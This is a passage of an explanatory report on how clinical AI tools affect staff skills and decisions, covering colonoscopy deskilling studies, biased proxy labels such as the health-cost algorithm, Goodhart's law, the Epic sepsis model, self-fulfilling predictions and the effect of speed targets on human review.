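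During the year, the researchers also responded to staff concerns by adding a display of colleagues' reasoning to the tool, beside the AI's predictions. It showed who had done what on a case, when and why. An entry might explain that a foreign patient's visa had limited the choice of treatment, a fact missing from the AI's data. Only clinicians could see these logs, and they could hide their names.

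Staff said seeing colleagues override the AI made them less inclined to accept its plans blindly, and some felt it sharpened their manual skills. One doctor said that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. That suggests the checking was useful, but nobody measured how well staff planned unaided before and after the display arrived.

A minority of staff had already come up with their own ways to practise. One person made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. The bet gave people some of the practice they lose when they only approve the AI's plans, because they had to commit to a judgement and got immediate feedback on it. But they learned only how close they had come to the AI's plan, which was not necessarily the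 best one.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Researchers have a firmer measure of skill in colonoscopy, the *adenoma detection rate*. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software marks suspicious growths on the live video, and the doctor decides whether to remove them.

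Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the date of an examination determined whether it used AI. The researchers compared examinations without AI from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

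That left 1,443 examinations by 19 endoscopists, who had 27.6 years of experience on average. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of changes compatible with the data, was a drop of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The rate fell at all four centres.

Both figures measure unaided performance, so they are more direct evidence of deskilling than anything from the radiotherapy study. But the comparison between them isn't randomised. Randomly switching the software on and off by date makes AI days comparable with non-AI days in the same months, but patients examined in winter may still differ from those examined in autumn. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI and deskilling, overlooks this when it cites the random assignment and concludes that exposure to AI substantially reduced doctors' ability.

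Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme between the two periods, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the software's introduction to 1,382 after it. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

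The patients examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the expected detection rate, and more often men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age, sex and the presence of alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the adjustment may have missed other differences.

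Budzyń and colleagues also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, of 12.1 points. This could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors might instead have changed their habits in a way that hurt their results without AI. They worked some days with AI and some without, so they could have carried a more relaxed way of searching from the AI days into the others. Patients would be no better off if this were the cause, but the remedy would be different.

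In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software. This was more than they found without it in the same period, but fewer than the 28.4% they had found before it arrived. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which software raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If it helped as much in Poland, doctors using it should have found adenomas more often than before. The data fit two explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case much of the apparent deskilling would not be real, or the doctors' own searching may have declined enough to cancel the software's benefit.

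In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They accept that this becomes unsafe if doctors can no longer recognise when the tool is misleading them. The Polish study didn't measure most of those other skills. Advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, but they were too rare for this to be strong evidence. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

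### Later results from Norway and Japan

The closest thing so far to a replication is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't depend on laboratory results. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

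The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and in 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided performance had changed significantly.

This result is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but a modest decline would be compatible with both it and the Polish finding. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. At the lower end, their rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%. The Polish interval runs from 11% to 47% lower odds, so the two intervals overlap between 11% and 24% lower odds.

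The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore disappear after the software is removed. A quick recovery would suggest reduced effort or altered attention more than lost ability. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software much, given that their detection rate didn't rise while they had it.

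A Japanese study ran AI and unaided examinations side by side for much longer. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed AI software in half of one centre's endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023 and divided patients equally between the rooms. They then matched patients with similar characteristics, leaving 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without. They tracked performance by plotting a running total of each group's results, where a lasting improvement or decline bends the curve.

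Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the software arrived kept up a higher rate in the rooms without it, while those who had found them less often showed no significant change. As in Poland, the study measured unaided performance among doctors who were still using AI, but over a far longer period. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that people may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some deskilling.

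Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also noticed that doctors in the Japanese data had found more of the dangerous lesions in the rooms without AI, and had detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate could rise while care got worse, because the extra adenomas would mostly be tiny.

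*Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. Okumura's team argues that software designed for small, subtle growths would make little difference to finding cancers that averaged about 2 cm across, so the patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. The small gap in high-grade adenomas, between groups of equal size, does little to support the distraction theory. The gap in cancers is harder to dismiss, but it comes from 47 cases in a study that did not randomise patients. The dispute is mainly about what doctors notice with the software on, and it doesn't overturn the finding on their unaided detection rate.

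### Better detection with the software on

The largest of these studies comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compares 42 facilities randomly chosen to receive detection software first with 97 that had not yet received it. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

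The random draw and the comparison sites make this much stronger evidence of the software's benefit than a simple before-and-after study, but it does not measure how well doctors perform unaided. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the researchers had no data on whether doctors used the software in any particular examination. About three-quarters of the 124 doctors who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations. The 54.9% is therefore mostly a result for doctors using the software, and their unaided detection could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

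Dominitz and colleagues describe potential deskilling as undetermined. A quarter of the doctors in the survey worried about over-reliance. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities, partly because of these results. The decision seems reasonable given the gain in detection, but it will leave fewer doctors who have never used the software to compare with those who have.

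There is even less evidence from other medical specialties. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after exposure to AI, the Polish one. The review includes no comparable result from radiology, where AI tools are common.

### Trainees who never learn the task alone

An experienced doctor may lose a skill by relying on AI, while a trainee may never develop it because the AI does the thinking through which they would have learned it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this second problem *never-skilling*. A related risk is *mis-skilling*, in which people learn the AI's mistakes as good practice. A before-and-after study can't easily detect never-skilling because trainees have no earlier level of competence to fall from, so researchers have to compare trainees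 who learned with AI against similar trainees who learned without it.

Radiology trainees build judgement by reading large numbers of routine scans, many of them normal. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) warns that this judgement may not develop in the same way if AI takes over the routine reading, but leaves open how large the effect would be. In colonoscopy, Dominitz asks whether trainees will learn to look for the software's green boxes instead of polyps.

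Some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from outside medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school mathematics students. Unrestricted AI help improved their practice work but left them doing worse on their own than students who had never had it. A version designed to tutor them largely avoided this harm. *Brainrot* describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI understood concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also didn't finish significantly faster.

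The limited evidence on trainee endoscopists is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of six endoscopists who had trained with or without detection software. Those who trained with it did better on measures of quality. The software gives trainees immediate feedback by pointing out growths they have missed, so it could plausibly teach them what to look for. But with only six doctors, one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

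The less experienced Norwegian doctors also showed no decline after using AI. However, they had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they had learned the basics without the software. Several contributed few examinations to the final phase, one of them only 14. After adjustment, the juniors' odds of finding a polyp were only 3% higher in the final phase than in the first, with a wide margin of error. The average time since a doctor's first examination in the study had grown by about 17 months between those phases, and a junior doctor might be expected to improve over that time. They may have missed some learning or already reached a plateau. A comparison group of juniors who never used the software would have helped to show which.

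Never-skilling can affect experienced staff too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a doctor with long general experience may know very little about a particular presentation. If AI supplies the answer each time a rare condition appears, a doctor with 20 years in the job may never learn to recognise it.

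## How the wrong prediction target distorts decisions

A doctor who has lost no skill and checks every recommendation can still decide badly if the tool predicts the wrong thing. The problem usually starts with choices made before staff see any output. Developers choose a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, and a performance score, such as accuracy or AUC, to judge how well it predicts that label. Then they, or the organisation that buys the tool, choose the threshold at which it raises an alert or recommends action.

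The label is nearly always a proxy, because organisations record what they can count. Courts have records of arrests but not of undetected crimes, and insurers know what they paid for a patient's care but not how much care the patient needed.

### Predicting cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use software to find the patients who most need the extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used commercial tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of their care the following year. Health systems treated that forecast as a measure of need.

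The researchers obtained the tool's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, together with their bills, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The tool gave Black patients the same scores as White patients who were less ill. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. The tool did not use race as an input. The gap arose because the tool predicted spending, and Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs each year than White patients with the same number of conditions. An accurate forecast of spending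 therefore understated how ill they were. The tool still looked fair when judged on cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients ranked in the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

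The study's best-known figure, 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the original tool's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at that threshold. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't known in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

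Doctors could correct the tool but changed the result little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%. A doctor considering one patient at a time cannot easily see that a sicker patient has a lower score.

The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. People who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the study may understate the gap. The study also relies on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme.

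According to a 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database, the tool's developer, Optum, repeated the analysis and found the same results. It then worked with Obermeyer's team on other variables, which reduced the bias by 84%. Optum still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", arguing that cost was only one of many elements in selecting patients and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The enrolment figures suggest that doctors' expertise was a weak safeguard. *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the state's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group a day after the study appeared, asking it to prove that the algorithm was not biased or stop using it.

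Researchers have since asked what would have caught the problem earlier. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured label. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes a *proxy audit* before deployment, in which the developer and the health system compare scores with clinical records for each group of patients. This audit would have exposed the gap only if someone had thought to compare the scores with health as well as cost.

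Giving a model more information about each person doesn't fix a bad label, and can make its effects worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of courts that want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime but have only arrest data. Imagine two defendants with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police catch more of the offences committed there, so that defendant has probably offended less often. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for this person, and a judge may wrongly take that to mean more crime.

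Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out an input if, after accounting for the model's other inputs, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. The rule is hard to apply because nobody observes the true outcome. To test it on 25,918 real felony cases, they had to simulate who would reoffend.

### Selecting on a noisy proxy

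Spending understated need for one group in particular. A proxy whose errors are purely random also distorts selection, in a way that simple mathematics can describe. Suppose each case has a true value *V*, such as a patient's need for care, and the tool measures only

*P* = *V* + *N*,

where *N* is noise. Let *V* and *N* be independent of each other and normally distributed (following the bell curve), each with an average of zero. The average true value among cases with a given score is then

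E[*V* | *P*] = *P* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*N*)),

where var stands for variance, a measure of spread. With normal variables, the expected true value rises in a straight line with the score. The slope of that line is the covariance of *V* and *P* divided by the variance of *P*. Because the noise is unrelated to the true value, the covariance is just var(*V*), and the variance of *P* is the sum of the two variances.

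If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a case that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5 and a case that scores 1 has one of 0.5. The shortfall grows with the score because the highest scorers tend to have both high true values and errors that raised their scores. An organisation that expects the selected cases to be as extreme as their scores will be disappointed, even though it was right to select them.

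As long as the noise is equally large for everyone, the ranking remains the best one available from the proxy. That changes if some records are sparser, and therefore noisier, than others. Suppose patient A scores 3 on a sparse record whose noise has three times the variance of *V*, and patient B scores 2 on a full record whose noise has the same variance as *V*. The expected true value is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 for A and 2 × 1/2 = 1 for B. The tool ranks A above B, although B probably needs more help.

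A bias against one group has a different effect. If the error averages −1 for a group instead of zero, a member who scores 3 is 4 points above the group's average score, and half of that distance reflects true value. The member's expected true value is therefore 2, compared with 1.5 for someone outside the group with the same score. The health-cost tool had this kind of error, and halving everyone's score would not have removed it.

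### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in past data is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. People now usually put *Goodhart's law* more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

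*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect in the equation above, where selecting on the proxy also selects for noise. A recruiter who interviews the ten applicants with the highest predicted performance will find them good on average, but not as good as predicted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction, while Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. Both views are right in a sense, because Bayes' rule corrects the recruiter's expectations but cannot recover information that the proxy never contained.

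*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes. For example, if most patients on a ward have raised blood pressure, a tool that ranks them for early discharge might learn that lower pressure goes with faster recovery. It could then rank patients with dangerously low pressure near the top.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the organisation's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. An insurer might find that claims with complete paperwork are rarely fraudulent and build a model that relies on this. If the insurer then changes its online form to reject incomplete claims, fraudsters will also have to fill in every box, and completeness will no longer help identify honest claims.

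*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another person with a different aim. If job applicants learn that software ranks CVs by similarity to the job advertisement, they can copy the advertisement's wording into their CVs. Staff may respond similarly when managers set them targets.

With the normal noise assumed above, raising the cut-off keeps raising the expected true value of the selected cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of stronger selection depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal and *strong* when it becomes harmful, and find that long tails favour a harmful effect. For example, if a misplaced decimal point makes a blood test result far too high, a tool that picks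 the single most abnormal result in a hospital could well pick that one.

### Accuracy when the outcome is rare

Even with a perfect label, the wrong performance score can make a useless tool look good. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. A system that flags nobody is right about the other 980, so it is 98% accurate. A second system flags 60 patients, 12 of them correctly. It misses 8 cases and raises 48 false alarms, so it is 94.4% accurate and scores lower than the system that finds no cases.

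Clinicians measure the two kinds of error separately. *Sensitivity*, the medical name for recall, is 60% here because the tool flags 12 of the 20 true cases. *Specificity*, the share of non-cases that the tool leaves unflagged, is 95% (932 of 980). *Positive predictive value*, the medical name for precision, is 20% because 12 of the 60 flags are correct.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 100 of the 1,000 patients were going to develop sepsis, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of 58%. A tool tested in an intensive care unit can therefore produce far more false alarms for each correct one on ordinary wards, where sepsis is less common.

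Whether the tool is worth having depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm. If a missed case does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the tool's 8 missed cases and 48 false alarms do as much harm as 848 false alarms, while flagging nobody misses all 20 cases and does as much harm as 2,000. If a missed case does only as much harm as three false alarms, the totals are 72 for the tool and 60 for flagging nobody. The two options do equal harm when a missed case is four times as harmful as a false alarm, because the tool raises 48 false alarms to find 12 cases.

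The same costs should determine the threshold. If *p* is a patient's risk, the hospital should raise an alert when

*p* × (cost of a missed case) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

If a missed case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold should be a predicted risk of 1/101, or about 1%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold should be 20%. A threshold of 50% makes sense only when the two errors are equally bad. This rule assumes that the predicted risks are well calibrated, that an alert prevents the harm, and that an extra alert does not make staff slower to respond to the next.

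### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on patients from outside the developer's data. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the results for 38,455 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

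Epic's model had a specificity of 83%. Together these figures imply that about 7 in 100 hospitalisations involved sepsis, so a system that never raised an alert would have been roughly 93% accurate, compared with roughly 80% for Epic's model. Staff could not have worked this out from their own patients, because they saw alerts one at a time and had no count of the cases the model missed.

Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies totaling 922,754 cases and obtained an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range across hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

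Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the original model's poor performance. One is that it used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can appear accurate by flagging those same patients. Another is that Epic had tested the model against a nonclinical definition of sepsis.

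In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, where the original kept running silently for comparison. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the new version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, about twice the original's 7% to 14%. Even so, about three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis.

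The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss far more cases than Emory does, even with the same model.

The result also depends on whether patients or individual scores are counted. The 13% figure for Michigan is the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis at some point in their stay. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and only 2% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours before sepsis. The patient-level figure may suit a hospital that wants a watchlist, but the 2% figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now.

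Both figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using its scores at that stage. This excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

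The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders and so help create the case it appears to predict. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. But all four health systems had been responding to the original model's alerts for some time, so the historical rates may already have included some of these cases.

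### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general mathematical treatment in 2020 and called it *performative prediction*. A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast that a patient will return to hospital may lead to a nurse's visit that prevents the return. Using the model therefore changes the data on which its developers later judge and retrain it.

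In an invented example, nurses give more help to patients with a higher predicted risk of readmission, and the actual readmission rate is 60% minus half the predicted rate. The first model learns from patients who had no extra help, so it predicts 60%. The nurses respond and the rate falls to 30%, which makes the model look badly wrong. Its developers retrain it to predict 30%, the nurses do less, and the rate rises to 45%. Further rounds of retraining bring the rate to 37.5%, then about 41%, and eventually 40%, where the prediction and the outcome agree.

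Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the outcomes that its own use produces, and they worked out when retraining leads to such a model. Retraining works in the example because each one-point rise in predicted risk lowers the outcome by only half a point. If each rise lowered the outcome by more than one point, the swings would grow with each round. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that under strong feedback a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. Its main result is that algorithms designed to minimise regret (their shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight) still achieve a form of stability however people respond.

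A stable model may not be useful. In the example, the first model made the worst forecast and led to the fewest readmissions, though it also used the most nursing time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves the related result that a model can be calibrated on the outcomes it influences and still have the largest average error of any model under consideration. For instance, if predicting a 50% chance makes an outcome 50% likely, the prediction is calibrated, but a different prediction might have made the outcome nearly certain.

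The same feedback can harm patients while the model appears to work, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows. In its example, a cancer centre wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. It uses the tumour's growth rate to predict who will live for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

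In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy helps only the patients with fast-growing tumours. The model predicts that these patients will die and the others will survive.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
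| Total deaths | 80 | 100 |
| Model's accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Model's AUC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. When everyone receives treatment, the model correctly identifies 80 of 120 survivors and 60 of 80 deaths, for an AUC of 0.71. Under the new policy, it correctly identifies 80 of 100 survivors and 80 of 100 deaths, for an AUC of 0.80. The new policy causes 20 more deaths, but both performance scores improve because the model predicted those deaths.

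Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, because the original records imply a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes, because treatment either did not change or changed only where it had no effect. But developers often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. The retrained model would be performatively stable, because it would predict 20%, fit the new data perfectly and keep denying treatment to the same patients.

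A beneficial model can also look like a failure. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. Doctors then give the drug to the high-risk group, and its heart attacks fall to 15. The model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups' outcomes are now more alike. If the hospital withdrew the model for poor performance and the high-risk patients stopped getting the drug, 25 more of them would have heart attacks.

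Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results like the 2021 sepsis validation may partly reflect successful prevention. This can't be ruled out for the 2021 data. However, the original sepsis model also did worse than its successor when it ran silently and no longer triggered alerts, so prevention is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations, harmful prophecies also appeared without extreme treatment effects. Doctors already use some predictions in the way the researchers warn about. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook, although the paper does not show that it has harmed anyone. To find out whether a model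 helps, the researchers recommend giving it to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

### When a proxy is good enough

Defenders of predictive tools reply that proxies are unavoidable. No database records a patient's need or an applicant's merit, and people who decide without software also rely on proxies, such as how confident someone seems in an interview. A tool with an imperfect label may still do better than these people.

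The noise model shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose a tool's errors have the same variance as the true value, and an unaided reviewer's errors have three times that variance. If each selects the top 3% of a large pool, the true values of the tool's choices will average 1.6 standard deviations above the pool's mean, and those of the reviewer's choices 1.1. Combining the two judgements with suitable weights would raise the average to about 1.7. That gain depends on the reviewer's errors being independent of the tool's, which is unlikely if the reviewer sees the tool's score before forming a view.

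This argument holds when the proxy's errors are random. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if a proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, adding information generally improves predictions of both. The argument is much weaker when the errors follow a pattern, as they did with health costs, or when acting on the prediction changes what is being measured. In those cases, a tool can make very consistent predictions that are wrong about the same people every time.

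The health-cost study shows that a different label would have changed who was selected far more than the doctors did. Comparing a tool only with unaided judgement can therefore make a poor label seem acceptable when a better one is available in the same records. The study does not show that doctors would have chosen better without the tool, because it had no data on whom they would have enrolled.

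An organisation can compare labels without measuring the true outcome for everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a method called AEquity on the health-cost data, comparing total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as labels. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, was enough to identify the least biased of the three. But the researchers already knew from Obermeyer's work that cost was a suspect label, whereas a hospital choosing a label for a new tool would first have to think of a better candidate.

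## How performance targets change the way staff use the tool

A tool can predict the right outcome and still lead to poor decisions if managers reward staff for something else. Goodhart's law applies here too, and staff, unlike a model, know what the target is and what happens to people who miss it. Managers can easily count the cases a reviewer closes in a day, but they can't easily tell how well the reviewer checked them, because careful and careless approvals leave the same record.

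### Rewarding one task when the job has two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic analysis of this problem. One of its examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills that the tests measured. Pay for results motivates effort, but it also affects how people divide their attention among their duties.

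A simple version of the model applies this to a reviewer who divides effort between speed, *s*, and checking, *k*. Each unit of effort on speed brings a reward of *a*, and each unit on checking brings *b*. The reviewer's payoff is

*a* × *s* + *b* × *k* − *C*(*s* + *k*),

where *C* is the personal cost of the work, which depends only on total effort. Moving one unit from checking to speed leaves *C* unchanged and changes the reward by *a* − *b*. If the organisation can't measure checking, it can't pay for it, so *b* is zero. Any reward for speed then makes it worthwhile to move all effort there, and a larger reward can't bring the checking back. The organisation may do better to pay a fixed wage, provided that staff will do a reasonable amount of both tasks without a bonus.

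Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that, in general, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for time. They suggest this is one reason so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure some of the output.

Most reviewers also want to get cases right, which makes *b* positive even when nobody pays for checking. A mild speed target may then do little harm, but a strong one can outweigh that motive. The threat of retraining or dismissal has the same effect as a bonus.

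### How many cases a reviewer can check

Suppose a reviewer in a benefits office has 480 minutes a day and handles 40 cases at 12 minutes each. The office introduces a tool that recommends a decision, and managers set a target of 160 cases, which leaves three minutes each. If an independent check takes eight minutes, the reviewer can check at most 60 cases, even if the other 100 take no time. If each unchecked case takes one minute to open and approve, the maximum falls to 45, and if each takes two minutes, it falls to 26.

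If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, the day's 160 cases contain eight errors on average. Even if staff caught every error in the cases they checked, checking 60 at random would find only three of the eight on average, and the office's records would still show a human decision in all 160 cases.

The highest target that leaves time to check every case is 60 a day, 50% more than before the tool. A target of 160 may still be reasonable if errors are easy to correct or if the reviewer can tell which cases need checking. But at that target, the office can't honestly claim that a person reviews each recommendation.

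Real organisations plan for this kind of increase. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) examined three large insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. In January 2019 one of them, CVS, expected its Medicare Advantage division to receive 16% more requests that year for advance approval of surgery and other procedures. It also expected the clinical team reviewing them to shrink from 242 people to 220, which would mean about 28% more requests per person. CVS was developing software to approve some requests automatically, so each reviewer's share may not have risen by that much, but the remaining requests would probably have been harder than average and taken longer to review.

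### nH Predict and the length-of-stay target

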